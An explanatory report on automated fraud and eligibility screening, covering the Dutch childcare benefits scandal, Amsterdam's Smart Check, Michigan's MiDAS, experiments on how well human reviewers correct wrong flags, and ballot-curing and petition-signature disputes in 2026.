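Parents who wanted to know what they had done wrong often got no answer. Civil servants could not see which inputs had produced a high score, so they could not explain why the model had selected someone. But they knew which documents they were asking for, and the authority consistently refused to explain its decisions. A better explanation of the score would therefore have helped parents only if officials had been willing to pass it on.

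The authority also had to show that its data-driven checks recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover their cost. Wrongly reclaimed money counted fully towards that target. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The public learned of the scandal in 2018, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

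### Counting and compensating the Dutch parents

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report to parliament. Amnesty calls the model a small part of a scandal that also involved harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and official silence. Some recognised parents may have been harmed by these without the model ever selecting them, so 43,753 is not a count of the model's false flags.

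The screening used to identify victims also produced errors. Officials first ran a quick test on each application and later did a full assessment that included the parent's own account. They recognised about 14,740 parents as victims only after the full assessment, a third of all those recognised so far. By the end of 2025, the compensation office had received 19,903 objections to its decisions under the various schemes, and 37% of its rulings on them were wholly or partly in the objector's favour.

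A recognised parent receives at least €30,000. The calculation includes, among other things, 25% of the sum the parent lost out on and €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted. The average award was €40,418. The government told the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that about 60% of victims had received the minimum. It has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole effort, more than six times the total of these awards, because the programme also pays off debts and compensates children and former partners. It aims to have compensated all parents financially by the end of 2027.

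The fixed minimum compensation saves time but can give some people too much and others too little. Amnesty objected that it included no redress for discrimination. More recently, the dispute has been about whether some people received too much. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, acknowledges questions that arose after a court ruling and press reports about possible overcompensation. The official count of 43,753 is too high if it includes people who suffered little harm, and too low if some victims never applied.

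### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair classifier

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud classifier that avoided these faults. Its program, Smart Check, scored new applications for social assistance. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government software, it used 15 pieces of information to label each application "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy". An employee then checked the label. Unlike the childcare model, Smart Check had a published description before its live test.

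*Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post on The Digital Speaker, a commentator's blog, reports that the city chose inputs that were not considered sensitive, consulted people outside the project, and used an "explainable boosting machine", a classifier that adds up a separate contribution from each input. An official can therefore see how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the score, which nobody could do with the Dutch tax authority's model.

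Leaving out nationality and sex does not prevent bias, because other facts about a person are correlated with both. According to the blog, the early version of Smart Check wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others. The city then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others while the classifier learned. The example below shows one common way to do this, using invented numbers.

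| | Foreign nationals | Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Labelled suspicious | 300 (30%) | 600 (15%) |
| Weight of each suspicious case | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Suspicious share after weighting | 18% | 18% |

The weights of the unsuspicious cases change too, so that each group keeps its original size. After weighting, the two groups have the same share of suspicious cases, and a classifier is less likely to penalise traits that are common among foreign nationals. But a suspicious Dutch case now counts twice as much as a suspicious foreign one. The classifier isn't given anyone's nationality, so it relies more on traits that the suspicious Dutch applicants share. If many of them were single mothers, for example, women of every nationality would get higher scores.

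Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam. After the reweighting, according to the blog, the program instead flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. The best evidence about the project comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, hosted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The reporters obtained several versions of the program and data on how it had scored real applicants. The fund's summary confirms that the live pilot, which ran from April to July 2023, was biased against women.

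A short pilot can't measure such a bias precisely. If it covered 1,000 eligible applicants, half of them women, and the program wrongly flagged 10% of both sexes, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly four percentage points. Chance can also hide a real gap of that size. But the city did not have to prove that Smart Check was unfair before it stopped using it. It had set out to prevent fraud while protecting people's rights, and it concluded from the pilot that the program was neither fair nor effective. SKOS, the Swiss welfare conference, gives the same reasons for the decision.

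Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check after a trial of a few months, whereas MiDAS ran for almost two years and Robodebt continued for about three years after heavy public criticism. This supports running pilots with published designs and an agreed aim. But dropping the program doesn't remove the bias from welfare checks. Smart Check learned from historical cases, so some of its errors may have come from people's earlier decisions. If the same officials now choose whom to investigate without it, applicants are better off only if those officials choose more fairly.

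### What happened to people afterwards

A wrong fraud finding can block the usual ways out of debt. Parents with the Dutch label could not pay in instalments. In Michigan, Cahoo and another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, filed for bankruptcy, and the agency went to court to stop them from clearing their debts to it. In Cahoo's case, it cited the alleged fraud.

Mendyk had moved, and the agency's questionnaires and notices went to the old address. Between 2014 and 2016 MiDAS collected $5,984 by taking tax refunds and part of Mendyk's wages. By then the agency was claiming $32,748. In 2017 Mendyk admitted fraud in a settlement and agreed to pay $6,794, but maintained in the lawsuit that the wrong figure on the claim had been a mistake. Someone facing a bill that large has a strong reason to sign such an admission even if it is false, so counting confessions would make a system like MiDAS look more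 accurate than it is.

Amnesty describes Dutch families who lost their homes or jobs, marriages that broke down, and parents with lasting mental health problems. Michigan's Senate Democratic leader spoke of bankruptcies, ruined marriages and lost property, according to MIRS News Service. These accounts show that serious harm occurred, but not how much of it the flags caused. Many of these families were already poor, and some would have run into debt anyway.

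Fewer people in Michigan seem to have received benefits after the state introduced MiDAS. Bridge Michigan reported that the share of jobless residents who qualified fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. But the state had also passed laws restricting eligibility two years before MiDAS, so it is unclear from this figure how much of the drop, if any, the software caused. It is also unclear how many eligible people stopped applying because they feared an accusation.

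Researchers could use the Dutch €3,000 limit to measure some effects of refusing payment plans reliably. A labelled parent who owed €2,950 was probably much like one who owed €3,050, but only the second automatically lost the chance to pay in instalments. If parents just above the limit later had more debt or worse health than those just below it, the refusal would be the likely cause. It is harder to establish whether wrongly accused people vote less, because many countries keep no public record of who voted. Neither the Michigan review nor the Dutch compensation programme was designed to answer that question.

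### Benefits can be repaid, but votes cannot

Election offices can learn most from how Michigan treated people who did not respond. A MiDAS questionnaire and a county's letter asking for proof of citizenship both give the person a short time to answer, and failing to reply can count against them. In Michigan, 7% of people appealed, yet the decisions were reversed for 70% of those who did not. An election office that receives few complaints about its flags therefore can't conclude that the flags are accurate. In West Bengal, where the threat of losing a place on the roll was widely publicised, about four in five of the people struck off by judicial officers appealed.

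Letters are also less likely to reach people in trouble. A family that has just lost its home has probably moved, and a notice about its voter registration may go to the old address, as Mendyk's notices did. One wrong flag can therefore make the next one harder to answer, even if the two come from unrelated offices.

If MiDAS had screened a voter roll, an even smaller share of its flags would probably have been correct. Only 15% of the fraud findings it made alone survived review. If 1% of the people it examined had committed fraud (an invented figure), under 2% of its flags would be correct on a roll where 0.1% of people are ineligible. This calculation uses Elkan's conversion between base rates and assumes that the software's error rates are the same in both settings.

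A language model could have improved one step by reading a claimant's own explanation, such as "I entered my pay after tax by mistake", which a multiple-choice form has no room for. It could not have established with certainty what the claimant had intended. It also would not have helped anyone who failed to reply if the rules still treated silence as proof of fraud.

Welfare screening and screening for political participation differ most in what an agency can undo. A welfare agency that is unsure about a claim can pay it and recover the money later if it proves invalid, or withhold payment and later pay with interest if it proves valid. Either mistake can be valued in money, and the Dutch government even set an amount for distress, at €1,000 a year. This is why Michigan could reopen 62,784 decisions two years after MiDAS stopped making them, and why each reversal still had some value to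 the person concerned.

An election office can't do the same, because a voter or candidate who waited nine months, as Bauserman did, would lose the chance to vote or run in any election held during that time. Before an election, however, the office can do something similar to paying a disputed claim by letting the person cast a ballot that officials set aside and count only once they confirm the person is eligible.

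## How often human reviewers correct a wrong flag

Agencies that screen people with software often answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. According to a Dutch algorithm register, for example, caseworkers advised by the program Avola have the final say, but the program's rights assessment includes no error rates (*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, 2026). Without them, nobody outside the agency can tell how much protection the caseworker offers. Measuring that protection requires the overturn rate, the share of false flags that a reviewer reverses.

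In the million-applicant example, the screen wrongly flags 9,990 eligible people. The number still excluded after review is

false flags × (1 − overturn rate)

so if reviewers reverse 70% of the false flags, 2,997 eligible people remain excluded.

| Overturn rate | Eligible people still excluded |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6,993 |
| 70% | 2,997 |
| 90% | 999 |
| 99.5% | 50 |

Suppose the office excludes everyone whose flag reviewers uphold. If a wrongful exclusion is as bad as a wrongful admission, this policy does less harm than admitting everyone only when the overturn rate is above about 90%. If a wrongful exclusion is 20 times as bad, the earlier limit of one in 200 applies, so the overturn rate must be above about 99.5%. Both figures assume that reviewers never clear an ineligible person.

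Real reviewers will clear some of the wrongly flagged people. If they are right about 70% of both eligible and ineligible people, they uphold 693 of the 990 correct flags. The office then excludes 3,690 people, of whom 81% are eligible, compared with 91% of those the screen flagged.

The 70% comes from a judge's remark about the document checks in West Bengal, not from a measurement. Forecasts in other fields also use assumed rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the genuine errors that software flags, and tries values from 60% to 100%. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice are better evidence of how they respond to it.

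### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people discount information that contradicts the machine. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. An official who upholds a false flag makes an error of commission. Errors of omission let ineligible people through.

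Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits a stereotype one already holds. It can lead to unfair exclusions even when the software treats groups equally. Suppose the 9,990 false flags are split equally between two groups, and reviewers reverse 80% of them for one group and 60% for the other. That leaves 999 people excluded in the first group and 1,998 in the second. The total is again 2,997, but two thirds of those people are in the second group.

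Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to algorithms and whether they do so more when a prediction matches a stereotype. The first gave 605 participants a prediction of teachers' performance, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants who were told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who were told that it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, found the same, but it also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction was attributed to an algorithm or an expert.

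The third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, found neither bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which may not last. Their test of automation bias is also narrow, because it compares deference to software with deference to an expert. Officials who defer equally to both would show no automation bias on this test, but they could still uphold a wrong flag against a voter.

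Dutch police officers responded similarly to a mock system that predicted crime. In *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. Officers like these would reject some wrong flags, but they would also resist a correct recommendation to clear someone they already suspected.

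### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests of human oversight, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Participants chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicants they chose performed well or repaid more. About a third decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

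Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the grades. Most would have earned more by following the AI's advice. They followed the fair and the generic AI equally often.

The advice still changed the pattern of decisions. Working alone, the professionals slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men and were biased against Italians. In the Commission's own summaries, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. Both can be true, because advice too weak to decide most cases will still shift the totals if it always influences decisions in the same direction.

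People followed biased advice far more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, with four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. The candidates were all men, and their résumés signalled their race. The researchers had checked that the work histories were of similar quality. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

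The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in education, age, income and interview score, so professionals had other grounds for choosing. In the American experiment, the candidates were about equally good, and nothing in the résumés contradicted the AI. A county clerk with a SAVE result and no other record of the voter's citizenship is closer to the American participants' situation.

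### Wrong answers from a language model

In the experiment closest to eligibility screening, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

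On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one, and about 19% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer by themselves.

Doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI were still misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered checking AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Assuming those physicians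 did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they got only about 62% of the altered ones right.

Experience does more to help reviewers correct wrong flags, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested categories, supposedly from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

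| Who answered | Comparison | Right in the comparison | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, 35 questions | No advice | 38% | 18.5% |
| Caseworkers, easy questions only | No advice | 75% | 29.7% |
| Physicians, six cases | Correct advice | 90.5% | 76.1% (errors in half the cases) |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |

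If false flags on a voter roll were like the easy SNAP questions, reviewers who could resolve 75% of them unaided would reverse only about 30% after seeing the flag. In the example, 6,993 eligible people would then remain excluded instead of about 2,500. The comparison is loose because these caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide cases. Gosciak and colleagues also chose incorrect suggestions that were plausible, and more than a third of the participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept those participants in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too.

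The caseworkers also rejected good advice, scoring only 65% on hard questions when the chatbot was always right. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions whether it was accurate or not. Reviewers who upheld 70% of all flags regardless of the facts would reverse 30% of both the false flags and the correct ones, so flag precision would stay at 9%.

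### Reviewers who caught the errors

Some reviewers do much better. In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. They reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of its responses, a figure that excludes any they all missed. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually spotted the inventions, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the model's errors were easy to check, though, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report did not mention.

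*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found similar resistance in practice, at an American child abuse hotline whose software sometimes displayed a wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine paid online workers to make judgments they knew nothing about. Studies that did find the bias in experts on familiar tasks generally found a weaker one. This pattern should not be relied on too heavily, because the radiologists showed the bias even though reading mammograms was their own work.

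Reviewers seem more likely to correct a wrong flag when they can check the software's advice against other information. *Fault Lines* (2026), based on interviews in the British public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, read the summary and found that it described something completely different. A colleague said that the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. The social worker knew the case, but an official seeing a stranger's file for the first time has only the papers to check against.

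Disagreement with the software is, by itself, weak evidence that human review works well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but typically with worse results.

### Why false flags survive review

Lack of time is the most obvious reason reviewers fail to correct wrong flags. Officials in West Bengal had, by the most generous estimate, a minute or two for each voter. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a report first issued in 2018, quotes the explanation that officials "rubber stamp" prepared decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. More time alone may not help. Caseworkers in the SNAP experiment spent about 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one, so they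 took no extra time to check the chatbot's suggestions.

Reviewers also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that offices adopt only AI systems that are very good at their task, which makes the remaining mistakes hard to detect. A reviewer who sees 40 flags a day from a screen with 95% precision will see about two false ones. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that frequent false alarms often lead people to disregard a warning system, so reviewers in the million-applicant example, where 91% of flags are wrong, might ignore the correct flags too and approve the 990 ineligible people.

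A more precise screen is still preferable. A screen with 95% precision would wrongly flag about 52 people in the example. Even if its reviewers upheld every flag without reading it, it would exclude far fewer eligible people than the original screen does when reviewers catch 70% of its errors.

Seeing the machine's answer first changes what people look for. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. An election official usually starts from a list with a heading like "potential noncitizens" and then looks for evidence about people already labeled that way.

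Written reasons can make this worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. Participants missed small but important errors when the display listed every step. Focusing on the steps gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the result too much. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate.

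According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. An image of the handwritten date, for example, would have helped Ilona Varga more than a paragraph of reasons.

Officials face more blame for wrongly admitting someone than for wrongly excluding someone. If an official clears a noncitizen, the case may reach a newspaper, while an eligible person who wrongly loses a registration may never learn who signed the letter. In the example, automatic exclusion becomes the better choice when a wrongful admission counts for more than about ten times as much as a wrongful exclusion. An official who expects blame to be that lopsided can best protect their own career by upholding every flag without reading the file.

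People who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly, according to research cited in *Computer Says No* (2021). In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when their evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. But relying less on the AI doesn't necessarily mean correcting more wrong flags, since an official who has to answer only for wrongly clearing people will focus on checking clearances.

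### What might raise the overturn rate

#### Judging before seeing the flag

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it, along with written reasons whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the machine.

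Hiding the software's result from reviewers is harder for an eligibility screen than for a mammogram. If reviewers receive only flagged files, they know the result before they open the first one. The office would have to mix in files that the software cleared and hide which are which. Matching each flagged file with a cleared one would double the work, although a smaller share of cleared files might be enough to keep reviewers unsure. Reviewers would also find some ineligible people among the cleared files whom the software had missed.

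#### Planted test cases

An office can measure its overturn rate by planting false flags. It flags the files of people whose eligibility it has already proved, mixes them into the ordinary pile, and counts how many of these flags reviewers reverse. If they reverse 70 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 60% and 78%, which is precise enough to show that the office is far below 99.5%.

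Planting false flags also gives reviewers more errors to find, which may keep them attentive, though no trial in an election office has tested this. The planted files have to look like real false flags. A citizen whose file includes a passport copy is much easier to clear than a naturalised voter whose only record is an old Social Security code. The office also has to make sure that no planted flag leads to a real letter or removal.

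#### Second reviewers

If a second reviewer checks every upheld flag and also reverses 70% of the false ones, the 2,997 wrongful exclusions fall to 899. That figure assumes the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the files of half the 2,997 people contain no proof of eligibility. A second official with the same files will uphold those flags too and reverse 70% of the rest, leaving about 1,950 people excluded. Signafide says at least two people check a signature before it is marked invalid, yet in 2026 an Arizona court let stand about a fifth of the signatures Signafide had flagged as duplicates.

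A second review helps more if it uses a different record, such as the driver's licence file that settled most of the cases in Travis County. But it also wrongly clears more ineligible people. If each reviewer independently judges 70% of ineligible people correctly and either can clear a file, only about 485 of the 990 correct flags remain.

In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections. An office that wants an independent second review from a language model would do better to leave the first verdict out of the prompt.

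#### Caseload limits

Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* links time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance, and *Computer Says No* cites evidence that lightening people's mental load reduces automation bias. Neither paper gives a maximum number of files a reviewer should handle in a day. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing the 10,980 flags in the example would take 3,660 hours, or 23 people working full time for four weeks. An office without enough staff could raise the flagging threshold so that reviewers get fewer, stronger cases.

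#### Publishing overturn rates

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies monitor how often each official overrides the AI. If an official never does, or seems to do so at random, that is evidence of a lack of meaningful oversight. The override rate is easy to collect, but it differs from the overturn rate because it depends on the quality of the screen as well as the quality of the reviewer. Reviewers who are right 70% of the time would override 66% of the flags in the example, but only about 33% if the screen's precision were 92%.

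To estimate how many people were wrongly excluded, someone has to re-examine a random sample of the flags that reviewers upheld, with more time and better records. In the example, reviewers uphold 3,690 flags, and a sample of 300 would contain about 244 false ones, which suggests roughly 3,000 wrongful exclusions in total. A smaller sample of the cleared files would show how many of the reversals were correct. Michigan did something similar when it reopened its MiDAS cases. It reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone through an investigator, but by then the people affected had spent months or years in debt.

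## Notice, correction and appeal before the deadline

In the million-applicant example, 2,997 eligible people are still excluded after the reviewers have finished. What happens next depends largely on what those people do. They may get a chance to cure the defect by fixing or explaining it, or they may appeal to another official or a court. Either way, they have to learn about the flag, answer it and get a decision before officials print or count the ballots.

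### Curing a mail ballot

American mail voters usually sign the ballot envelope, and in many states election staff compare the signature with older ones on file. According to Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2024*, election offices rejected 584,463 mail ballots in the 2024 general election, or 1.2% of those cast. They cited a non-matching signature for 40.7% of the rejections, or about 238,000 ballots.

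In some large counties, software makes the first comparison of signatures. Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, used a machine in 2020 that compared images of the signatures, accepted about 30% and passed the rest to staff. California lets such software accept a signature, but only people can reject one, and two officials have to agree. Under that rule, when the software wrongly flags a signature, staff spend time checking it, but the voter is affected only if the officials repeat the mistake.

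The office then contacts the voter. Washington State counties send a letter with a form to sign and return. The Alameda County Registrar of Voters' *Curing Ballots* says Californian voters will get a notice by post that explains the problem, and possibly an email or phone call if the office has those details. The Arizona Secretary of State says voters there can get a text message with a secure link, upload a photo of their driver's licence and confirm the signature electronically.

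The time voters have to fix a ballot problem varies by state. Michigan's deadline was 5 p.m. on the Friday after the November 2026 election (Reiter, 2026, *Election Day Is Over, But Your Ballot May Still Need Attention!*). Arizona gave voters five days after its July primary to resolve a signature mismatch, but voters who forgot to sign had to do so by the close of polls (ACLU of Arizona, *What is ballot curing?*). Mississippi officials said in November that there were "no steps for curing a mail-in" ballot (Saksa, 2026, *Confusion over Mississippi mail ballot curing rule puts votes at risk*). About a third of states offer no way to fix a mail ballot.

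The table shows how many voters respond in states that let them cure a flagged ballot. The Washington figures come from *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) and include unsigned envelopes. The Nevada figures come from *Cured Ballots in the Nevada 2026 Primary* (2026), a report by All Voting is Local, a nonpartisan voting rights group. The last column is the share of all returned ballots that officials flagged and voters did not cure.

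| Election | Ballots flagged | Flagged ballots cured | Ballots lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State, 2020 to 2024 | 1.6% | About 60% | 0.6% |
| Nevada, 2024 primary | 2.8% | 45.9% | 1.5% |
| Nevada, 2026 primary | 1.4% | 61.5% | 0.5% |
| Clark County, 2026 primary | 0.87% | 50.7% | 0.4% |
| Washoe County, 2026 primary | 2.7% | 70.0% | 0.8% |

Washoe County, which includes Reno, persuaded a far larger share of its flagged voters to respond than Clark County did, yet it lost about twice the share of ballots because it flagged ballots at three times the rate. An office that reports only its cure rate can look good while excluding more people. In Nevada, voters aged 18 to 21 had the highest flag rate and the lowest cure rate.

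In Washington, about 150,000 flagged ballots were never cured over the five years, and nobody knows how many came from eligible voters. The cured ballots came from the right people, so at most about 40% of the flagged ballots can have been returned by someone else, and the true share is probably tiny. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the recorder's office flagged about 30,000 of roughly 700,000 ballots in November 2025 and rejected 5,903 over signatures, according to Phoenix New Times' *Did the county recorder reject thousands of legitimate ballots?*. Stephen Richer, the previous recorder, guessed that fewer than five of the 5,903 were attempts at fraud.

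If the critics are right, people caused that spike. The new recorder, Justin Heap, had introduced a check by two people from different parties and hidden from them the voters' phone numbers and addresses, which earlier reviewers had used as additional evidence. Heap said that an all-mail election brings in people who normally vote in person and have fewer signatures on file. But the county had rejected only 0.1% and 0.3% of ballots in its all-mail elections of 2021 and 2023, compared with 0.8% in 2025. Beck (2026) reports in *Why more Maricopa County mail ballots were rejected compared to 2022* that the county's rejection rate in November 2026 was also higher than at the previous election for governor.

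Arizona lets voters skip signature verification by showing identification when they drop off a mail ballot. Hupka (2026) reported in *Did a new voting option help speed up election results in Arizona?* that more than 75,000 voters did so in November 2026, about a quarter of those who dropped off ballots on Election Day. Because these voters proved their identity in person, officials did not have to contact them later about a mismatched signature.

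### What early notice is worth

The best measurement of notice comes from Pennsylvania, where counties set their own rules. *Reducing Lost Votes by Mail* (Meredith, Morse and Stark, 2026) studied 15,902 voters whose 2024 mail ballots the counties had recorded as defective. The defects were missing secrecy envelopes and incomplete declarations, not mismatched signatures. When a county recorded a defect in the state database, the system emailed the voter if it had an email address, and the voter's name appeared in a file that campaigns could download almost daily.

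Voters were about 25 percentage points more likely to get a vote counted if the county recorded a defect in their ballot before Election Day rather than on the day. Being able to correct the defect before Election Day added about 10 points, and automatically sending back the ballot or a replacement added about 25.

Counties chose their own policies, so those with different policies may also differ in other ways that matter. Meredith and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing voters within counties and taking account of party. They also warn that the effects may be smaller where voters care less about the result than Pennsylvania voters did that year. The finding about automatic replacement is still useful for other screens, because automatic replacement removes a step the voter would otherwise have to take.

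Many people can't be notified by email. About 20% of those who requested a mail ballot for Pennsylvania's 2026 primary gave no email address, according to Spotlight PA (2026), and some of them may have received no notice that their vote was at risk.

### Ariel Drissman's petition

Human officials made every decision when Ariel Drissman tried to stand for a judgeship in Oakland County, Michigan. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Drissman v Michigan Department of State* (2026), Drissman needed 4,000 valid signatures and filed 4,716. The county clerk accepted 3,862. The state's Bureau of Elections then compared signatures with the voter file and found that the clerk had wrongly struck 23, so the petition was still 115 short.

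| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | The three days for requesting a state review end |
| 13 to 22 May | Drissman sends statements from 111 voters who say they signed |
| 29 May | The Bureau's director rejects the request without considering the statements |
| 4 June | The Court of Appeals rules against Drissman |
| 5 June | The state has to certify the candidates |

Drissman asked for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a clear legal duty. The judges found no such duty, because Michigan law lets officials judge signatures by comparing them with the voter file and does not require them to consider documents that arrive after the deadline. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the 111 people had signed. A few days later, the state Supreme Court declined to take the case (Dorsey, 2026, *Judge Candidate Loses Ballot Challenge At Mich. High Court*).

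Accepting the 111 statements would have raised the petition's total from 3,885 signatures to 3,996, four short of the requirement. Drissman gave the court eight more statements in a reply brief, and if all 119 had restored a signature, the petition would have passed by four. Another 53 signatures came from voters who had signed twice. Michigan rejects both signatures in that case, while Arizona keeps one.

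The judges enforced the law but wrote that they doubted whether it "rightly limits review of legitimate ballot-access considerations". The timing supports their doubt, because the last statement arrived a week before the director replied, leaving officials time to read it.

### Signatures the sponsors could not see

Three months later the same method kept a proposed constitutional amendment off Michigan's ballot. The amendment would have required proof of citizenship to vote. Its sponsors needed 446,198 valid signatures and filed 709,841 on 4 March. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Americans for Citizen Voting-Michigan v Board of State Canvassers* (2026), staff checked a random sample of 1,000 signatures, of which 629 had to be valid.

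| Step | Valid signatures in the sample |
|---|---|
| Staff's first count | 692 |
| After opponents' challenges | 612 |
| After the Board accepted 14 of 23 sworn statements | 626 |
| Needed | 629 |

Staff had rejected 94 signatures because staff thought they did not match the voter file. The sponsors asked to see the signatures on file, even in private and under a confidentiality agreement, but the Bureau refused. It told them to collect sworn statements from the signers instead. The report came out on 17 August, and the sponsors had five days to find the 94 people and found 23 of them.

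The Board of State Canvassers, whose four members make the final decision, rejected four of the statements because their signatures also failed to match the file. After two-to-two votes, it rejected five more as late, although the sponsors say all four members accepted that those signatures were genuine.

The Supreme Court denied relief on 3 September, a day before the state had to tell counties what would be on the ballot. Justice Elizabeth Welch reasoned that the law makes the voter file the standard and that the sponsors had received more process than the law requires. Justice Brian Zahra, dissenting in part, argued that a notarised statement is sworn testimony, and that comparing its signature with a hidden record reduces it to the same kind of evidence the signer is trying to rebut. A person whose handwriting has changed would fail both the original check and this one.

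Zahra also noted that three signatures are well within the sample's margin of error. For a sample of 1,000, that margin is about 30 signatures either way. The petition's opponents said that one person had signed 38 times and that at least 100 signatures in the sample were duplicates. Those problems justify striking duplicates, but they have little bearing on whether a particular voter's sworn statement is true.

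### Meenakshi Natarajan's nomination

A human returning officer also ended the candidacy of Meenakshi Natarajan, an Indian National Congress politician seeking a seat in the upper house of India's parliament. On 9 June 2026 the officer rejected the nomination because Natarajan's affidavit had not disclosed a pending criminal case.

The parties disagreed about what a candidate must disclose. Natarajan's lawyer relied on a statute that covers serious cases in which a court has framed charges, and no court had done so here. The other side relied on the official form, which asks about pending cases in general and has a row for whether charges have been framed. That row would be pointless if only charged cases counted, so the officer's reading was at least plausible. But a candidate who followed the statute could plausibly have left the case out.

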